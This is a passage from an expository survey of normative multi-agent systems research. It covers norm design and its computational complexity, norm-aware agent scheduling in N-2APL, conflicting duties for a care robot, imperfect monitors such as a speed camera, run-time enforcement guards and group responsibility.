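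The effect of a fine set up like this depends on drivers' preferences. Two drivers who each use the car park alone may value the outcomes differently. The first gives 3 to parking without paying or being fined, 2 to parking without a fine, 1 to parking at all, and 0 to anything else. The second gives 2 to parking without paying at the machine, 1 to parking at all, and 0 to anything else.

| Choice | First driver, no norm | First driver, with norm | Second driver, no norm | Second driver, with norm |
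|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park without paying | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Pay and park | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Drive on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The norm makes the first driver pay. The second driver's list does not mention `fine50`, so this driver still parks without paying. The norm set therefore implements payment if $\textit{Prefs}$ contains only the first driver's preferences, but not if it contains both drivers'. Both results are mathematically correct, but the guarantee's practical value depends on whether the designer has listed the preferences of the drivers who actually turn up.

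Bulling and Dastani acknowledge much of this. They write that a designer can steer agents in almost arbitrary ways because norms and preferences use the same facts, and they suggest limiting which facts a norm set may change. They also suggest giving each agent its own facts to care about, so that a designer can include agents who are indifferent to sanctions. In a further variant, only some of the agents behave rationally, and the norms have to work whatever the others do. This is closer to a real car park, but the norms must meet a stricter requirement.

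Nash equilibrium is a strong assumption. It rules out gains for one agent acting alone, but two agents might still gain by changing their strategies together, and Bulling and Dastani leave robustness against groups to later work. The definition of implementation is also met trivially when a game has no equilibrium, because every statement about all its equilibria is then true. Suppose two agents each show one side of a coin, and agent 1 wants the sides to differ while agent 2 wants them to match. Whatever they show, one of them would rather switch, so the game has no equilibrium and even an empty norm set implements any behaviour. A designer should therefore check separately that an equilibrium exists.

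In *Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems*, Perelli (2019) uses norms to address two separate problems, creating an equilibrium that has the desired behaviour and ruling out the equilibria that lack it.

### The cost of checking and of finding norms

Verifying a norm set means showing that for every combination of strategies, either some agent has a better alternative or the path is as desired. This "for every, there is" structure puts the problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes above NP. Bulling and Dastani prove that it is $\Pi_2^P$-complete. Deciding whether a suitable norm set exists adds another "there is" at the front, and that problem is $\Sigma_3^P$-complete.

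An agent with two possible actions in each of 20 states has $2^{20}$ strategies, about a million, and two such agents have about a trillion combinations of strategies. As with the earlier results for ATL, the complexity is measured in the size of a model that lists every state.

In *Norm-based mechanism design*, Bulling and Dastani (2016) extend the work and conclude that the complexity is high but comparable to that of related problems. They also provide an executable language for environments and show that its programs generate concurrent game structures, so the analysis applies to programs as well as to abstract games.

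According to *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (2023), checking whether an LTL formula holds on some equilibrium path is 2EXPTIME-complete when the agents have LTL goals. Bulling and Dastani avoid this complexity partly by limiting the agents to strategies without memory. The 2023 paper studies designers who offer rewards to make a formula hold on some or all equilibria.

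Verification is much easier when it leaves out what the agents want. *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems*, a survey by Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2018), gives the time needed to check whether a system can violate a norm at all. If the violation is a formula of computation tree logic, which describes branching futures, this time grows only in proportion to the size of the system times the length of the formula.

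### Deadlines and changing norms

The simple parking rule fines drivers before they can reach the ticket machine. A norm with a deadline avoids this. In the notation of the survey, one could write

$$(\text{carParked},\; O(\text{pay}),\; \text{tenMinutes},\; \text{fine50})$$

The obligation to pay takes effect when the car is parked. A driver who hasn't paid within ten minutes is fined when that time runs out. The obligation stays in force even if the condition that triggered it no longer holds, so a driver who leaves after two minutes without paying still gets the fine. Whether an empty parking space involves a violation therefore depends on what happened earlier, so a checker has to look at whole runs instead of single states.

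In *Reasoning about Normative Update* (2013), Alechina, Dastani and Logan study what happens when a designer adds a set of such norms to an existing system. They ask whether agents can still bring about a given state without incurring more than a specified number of sanctions. For example, a delivery company might want to know whether its van can finish the round with at most one fine. The answer requires no assumption about equilibrium, but it shows only whether the van can do this, not whether it will.

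Some critics doubt that temporal logic suits real norms. The survey discusses an example from privacy law in which collecting personal data without a court's permission is forbidden, though destroying the data unread excuses it, and collecting medical data is forbidden unless collecting personal data is permitted. One critic translated "permitted" as "will eventually happen" and got a run that satisfied all the formulas although someone had illegally collected medical data. Alechina and her co-authors reply that the fault lies in the translation. They describe the forbidden runs directly instead:

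$$F(\neg C \land (D \lor (A \land \neg F B)))$$

Here $C$ is the court's permission, $A$ and $D$ are the collection of personal and medical data respectively, and $B$ is the destruction of the personal data. The formula picks out the right runs. The reply is enough to classify behaviour as compliant or violating, which is all a monitor or sanction rule needs, but it does not give a general logic of permission.

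Designers also add norms to systems that already have some. In *Reasoning about Dynamic Normative Systems*, Knobbout, Dastani and Meyer (2014) treat each addition as an update and define its effect for various types of norm, so that designers can reason about the changed system before running it.

More recently, Alechina, Logan and Perelli (2025) studied the cost of norms in *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms*, which cites both the 2013 paper and Bulling and Dastani's 2016 article. Their norms have internal states, so what they forbid can depend on the past. In their example, two vehicles cross at an intersection, and a norm acts as a traffic light, stopping each one on alternate turns. The objective is that the first vehicle can always cross again without a crash.

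If that vehicle is an ambulance, stopping it might cost 100, and stopping the other vehicle 1. The traffic light's most expensive step then costs 100. A norm that stops only the other vehicle, on every second turn, costs 1 and still meets the objective, because the ambulance can cross on those turns and choose to wait on the others.

Finding a norm that stays below a given cost per step is no harder, in terms of complexity class, than finding any norm that works, although both take at least exponential time. Minimizing the average cost can be impossible. In one example game, a norm has to force the system into a certain state again and again. If it does so every $n$ steps, the average cost is $1/n$, so a longer interval always lowers the average, but a norm that never intervenes fails. One can only get arbitrarily close to zero, using norms that need more and more memory.

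All these norms work by regimentation, and the authors leave sanctions to future work.

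## When agents comply, and what monitors can detect

Sanctions leave the decision to the agent, so predicting compliance requires knowing how the agent decides. *Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) describes how one kind of agent does this. Agents written in N-2APL, the paper's extension of 2APL, may violate a norm and accept the sanction when complying would mean giving up something more important. A conference reviewer written in N-2APL might miss a review deadline because of a family emergency and end up on the organisers' blacklist.

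The organisation notifies the agent of each norm that applies to it. The agent turns an obligation into a goal with a deadline and ranks it by how strongly it prefers to avoid the sanction, since it has no other reason to do the review. It keeps prohibitions on a separate list and ranks them in the same way. The programmer supplies the ranking, the duration of each plan, and the facts that the plan's actions make true.

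### Two reviews and five hours

Suppose the reviewer has two reviews to write, each of which takes three hours. The first is due at hour 4 and the second at hour 5, and missing the second carries the heavier sanction. Reviewing needs the agent's full attention, so a programmer would mark both plans as atomic, which means that the agent can't run them at the same time. (It can still eat a sandwich on a train while it reviews, because eating and travelling are not atomic.)

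A set of plans is feasible if its atomic plans don't overlap, no new atomic plan interrupts one already under way, and every plan $\pi$ satisfies

$$ne(\pi) + et(\pi) - ex(\pi) \le dl(\pi)$$

Here $ne$ is the time the plan next runs, $et$ its total duration, $ex$ the time the agent has already spent on it, and $dl$ its deadline. Each review is feasible alone, but together they take six hours and the later deadline is at hour 5, so the pair is not feasible in either order.

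The scheduling algorithm considers plans from the highest priority to the lowest. It rejects any plan that would violate a higher-priority prohibition. It keeps a non-atomic plan that can meet its own deadline. It keeps an atomic plan if the plan fits among the others in order of deadline without making any of them late. Here the algorithm starts with the second review and places it at hour 0. The first review is due earlier, so it would have to go in front, and the second would then run from hour 3 to hour 6, finishing an hour late. The algorithm therefore rejects the first review. The agent writes the second and incurs the sanction for the first. If it had started with the earliest deadline, it would have incurred the heavier sanction.

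The published pseudocode needs a small correction because it moves the second review's start to hour 3 before checking the deadlines and doesn't move it back after rejecting the first review.

### What keeps the decision fast

An ideal agent would always commit to the best feasible set of plans. If priorities are numbers, the best set is the one with the highest total priority, and finding it is NP-complete. When all plans have the same deadline, this is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit in a limited space, except that the limit is time.

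N-2APL has a weaker standard. An agent may leave out a plan only if the plan can't meet its deadline even if it runs alone, clashes with chosen plans of equal or higher priority, or violates a prohibition of equal or higher priority. Alechina and colleagues prove that their algorithm always finds a set of plans that meets this standard, in time quadratic in the number of plans. The set may not be the best. Suppose three reviews have the same priority and are all due at hour 4, and one takes four hours while the others take two hours each. The agent may consider the long review first and then have no time for the two short ones.

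Priorities in N-2APL are only a ranking, so an agent would miss any number of workshop reviews to deliver one for a major conference. This suits a reviewer who can't say how many workshop reviews a conference review is worth, but it works less well for fines, because a programmer can't express that ten small fines cost more than one large one.

Lifting the other restrictions also makes scheduling hard. If a prohibition can expire at a set time, a plan that would violate it now may be harmless later, so the agent has to work out when each plan may start as well as when it must end. The scheduling problem is then strongly NP-complete. The same problem arises if a plan needs the agent's full attention for only some of its steps. It also arises if actions in the outside world have to be executed one at a time, because a plan's duration then depends on what else the agent is doing. An agent without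 the detailed timings avoids the computation, but it may commit to plans that it later has to abandon. If atomic plans had to run entirely alone, the agent would face a different NP-hard problem.

Alechina and colleagues distinguish "social" agents, which rank every obligation above their own goals, from "selfish" agents, which do the reverse. A social agent fulfils its obligations if it has feasible plans for them, but the plans must be feasible together, so even a social reviewer would miss one of the two deadlines above. In the worst case, a selfish agent may incur every sanction in the system.

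Social agents are guaranteed to comply, provided that durations are fixed and known in advance and the programmer has listed every effect of every plan. If the second review turns out to take six hours, the agent misses both deadlines, although it could have finished the first review on time.

Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues, in *A Framework for Programming Norm-Aware Multi-Agent Systems*, built the first implementation of N-2APL and connected it to 2OPL. To keep the agents' reasoning fast, they had to restrict the organisation's norms. For example, prohibitions never expire. They applied the framework to GeoSense, a game that combines physical and virtual play, where a norm might forbid a truck to enter an area, with a penalty of 500 points. In N-2APL's model, the organisation sanctions each violation separately, but the agent only checks whether a plan would violate the prohibition at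 all. A route that enters the area ten times would lose 5,000 points, but the agent would rate it no worse than a route that enters once.

### Buying a ticket or driving instead

Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues noted in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* (2026) that N-2APL agents can knowingly violate a norm but can't add steps to a plan to comply, or choose a different plan because of a norm. Their own example agent can walk to work, share a ride, drive or take public transport, which requires a ticket. The programmer turns the ticket norm into an extra goal with three plans: buy a ticket, travel without one, or do nothing if the norm doesn't apply. A link from the public transport plan triggers this goal.

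The programmer also labels each option with its consequences, such as the ticket price, or the likely fine and loss of reputation. The agent compares the labels according to its preferences, so a heavy fine might lead it to buy a ticket or to drive instead. This works in existing BDI languages without changes to their interpreters.

Prohibitions on a state are harder, because BDI platforms have no built-in way to predict which states a plan will lead to. Winikoff and colleagues suggest forbidding the action that leads to the state, so "don't be on the train without a ticket" becomes "don't board without a ticket". They acknowledge that the two are not equivalent. For example, a passenger whose ticket expires during the journey violates the first norm but not the second.

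### A robot with two duties

Some sets of norms leave an agent no way to comply, whatever its priorities. *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2015) describes a care robot that must leave the room immediately when the patient's family comes in, and must hold a device immediately when the physician asks. If both happen at once, no single action satisfies both norms. The robot can stop, but then it complies with neither.

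An agent complies weakly if every action it takes satisfies the norms, so it may stop when no action would satisfy them. It complies strongly if every step of every run satisfies the norms and it never stops for lack of a compliant action. In the execution mechanism that van Riemsdijk and colleagues propose, the agent first looks for a compliant action among those it would choose anyway. If there is none, it may take any other compliant action, even one its program would never have chosen. It stops only if no compliant action exists.

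They prove that an agent complies strongly if and only if none of its runs reaches a conflicted state. In such a state, every way of continuing requires an action the agent can't perform, an action another norm forbids, or two actions at once. The agent considers only its next step, so it may enter a conflicted state it could have avoided by planning ahead. They also prove that if the norms are consistent, some possible agent complies strongly with them, but that agent may need abilities the actual robot lacks. Norms that only forbid actions never lead an agent into a conflicted state, because it can always wait.

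### A camera that misses 70

An agent that weighs sanctions has reason to consider whether anyone will notice a violation. N-2APL agents treat the sanction as certain. In *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) mention a design by Fagundes and others in which the agent also considers the probability of detection. Suppose parking costs 4 euros and the fine is 50. If one violation in ten leads to a fine, not paying costs 5 euros on average, so an agent that cares only about money pays for parking. If one in twenty does, the average falls to 2.50 euros and the agent doesn't pay. Yan and colleagues also criticise N-2APL for tying each sanction tightly to its norm. They write separate rules for sanctions, and these rules can waive a fine in an emergency, for example.

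In *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014) define a monitor by the yes-or-no questions it can answer about each state. If the answers for two runs match at every step, the monitor can't tell the runs apart. A monitor is perfect for a norm if it can distinguish every run that obeys the norm from every run that violates it.

In their example, a road has a speed limit of 60 mph between positions 1 and 3, and cars drive at 60, 70 or 80. The monitor can identify a car's position, but its camera can tell only whether the speed is above 70. The norm is

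$$(p_1,\; P(p_2 \land (s_{70} \lor s_{80})),\; p_3)$$

This prohibition takes effect at position 1, forbids driving at 70 or 80 at position 2, and ends at position 3. The monitor is imperfect for this prohibition because the answers are the same for a car at 60 and a car at 70.

One remedy is to combine monitors into one that can check the norm, which Alechina and colleagues report that Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout studied in 2013. For instance, a device that measures only speed and one that measures only position can together check a local speed limit. The 2014 paper instead keeps the monitor and changes the norm. The new norm may use only conditions the monitor can check, and any violation of it must also violate the original. The best such norm misses the fewest violations of the original.

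There is a general recipe for finding it. Write $x^-$ for a condition that is true only when the monitor's answers guarantee $x$, and $x^+$ for one that is true whenever they leave $x$ possible. Prohibitions and obligations then change as follows:

$$(c, P(\varphi), d) \mapsto (c^-, P(\varphi^-), d^+) \qquad (c, O(\varphi), d) \mapsto (c^-, O(\varphi^+), d^-)$$

A prohibition applies only when it has certainly taken effect, covers only what is certainly forbidden, and ends as soon as its deadline may have arrived. In the road example, the new norm forbids only 80.

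| Speed | Under the original norm | What the camera can tell | Under the new norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Allowed | 70 or less | Not reported |
| 70 | Violation | 70 or less | Not reported |
| 80 | Violation | Above 70 | Reported |

The monitor misses violations at 70 but never reports anyone falsely. (The paper also treats the speed limit as an obligation, but a misprint there would oblige drivers to do 80.)

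Alechina and colleagues avoid false reports so that the system never punishes anyone unfairly. If missed violations did more harm than false reports, a designer could widen the prohibition instead of narrowing it. In this example, that would be useless because the camera can't distinguish 60 from 70 and the wider norm would forbid every speed.

The new norm also changes what drivers have reason to do. According to the paper, norm-aware agents need to know which norms are actually in force. A driver who knows this camera's limits can drive at 70 without risking a fine, so even drivers who dread the fine have no reason to slow down to 60.

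Finding the best replacement can take exponential time, because a monitor with $k$ questions can give up to $2^k$ combinations of answers. If a standard assumption from cryptography holds, every method takes exponential time in the worst case.

### Blocking a violation in advance

A monitor like this one detects violations only after they have happened. In *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015) study how to prevent them with a guard, a function that takes the system's history so far and returns the next states it allows.

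One of their examples works like a warehouse in which a cart must never enter a certain room. At a fork, the cart can turn right, where it is safe, or left into a corridor that leads to a second corridor and then to the forbidden room, with no way back. If the guard looks three steps ahead, it detects the room and blocks the left turn. With a lookahead of two steps, it detects only the corridors and allows the turn. Once the cart is in the first corridor, the room is within range, but every way forward leads there, so the guard blocks every move and the system is stuck.

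For a norm of the form "never enter this state", a guard that looks ahead as many steps as the system has states can always allow exactly the runs that comply, which Alechina and colleagues call perfect enforcement. One can also list in advance every state from which a violation is unavoidable, here the two corridors and the room. Computing this list takes polynomial time in the size of the system, and the guard then only has to check the next state against it.

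A guard cannot, however, exactly enforce a norm that requires something to happen eventually, with no deadline. If the cart must eventually recharge, it complies however long it waits, provided it recharges in the end. A guard that blocks no compliant run must therefore always allow one more step of waiting, so it also allows the cart to wait forever. The guard can enforce the norm only by adding a deadline, such as ten steps, which rules out some compliant runs.

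All this requires a complete model of what the system can do. The guarantees in the 2015 paper also assume a guard that perfectly observes and remembers the past, so they don't automatically apply when the monitor is as limited as the speed camera.

### After a violation

Designers can also revise norms after seeing how agents behave. Dastani has worked on this with Davide Dell'Anna, Fabiano Dalpiaz and others. His dblp bibliography lists a 2018 paper on revising norms at run time with Bayesian networks, a 2019 paper on revising norms and sanctions based on agents' preferences, and a 2022 article on revising conditional norms from data.

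Revision based on observed behaviour depends on what the monitor records. Suppose 100 cars pass the speed camera at 80, and the operator doubles the fine. If 60 drivers slow to 70, a speed the camera doesn't record, recorded violations fall from 100 to 40, although all 100 drivers still break the limit. An operator who relied on the camera's figures would think the new fine worked much better than it did.

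A bad outcome can occur even when every agent obeys the norms, and then a list of violations can't settle who is responsible. Suppose a bridge can carry 10 tonnes and each lorry on it may weigh up to 5. Four lorries of 4 tonnes each drive onto it at once, and it collapses under 16 tonnes. Every driver obeyed the weight limit, and none could have prevented the collapse by staying away alone, because the other three lorries weigh 12 tonnes. So if we judge each driver separately by whether the bridge would have collapsed anyway, none of them is responsible. But any two of them could have prevented the collapse by staying away together, which is a reason to ask about the responsibility of groups.

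Several of Dastani's recent publications concern responsibility and causation among many agents. For 2025, dblp lists an article with Maksim Gladyshev, Alechina and Dragan Doder on group responsibility for exceeding a risk threshold in one-shot games, in which each agent acts only once. It also lists *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, with Sylvia Kerkhove and Alechina. An earlier paper, *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (2019), covers responsibility when agents don't know everything about their situation. In the bridge example, if the drivers couldn't see one another, two of them could have prevented the collapse, but none of them could have known that they needed to.
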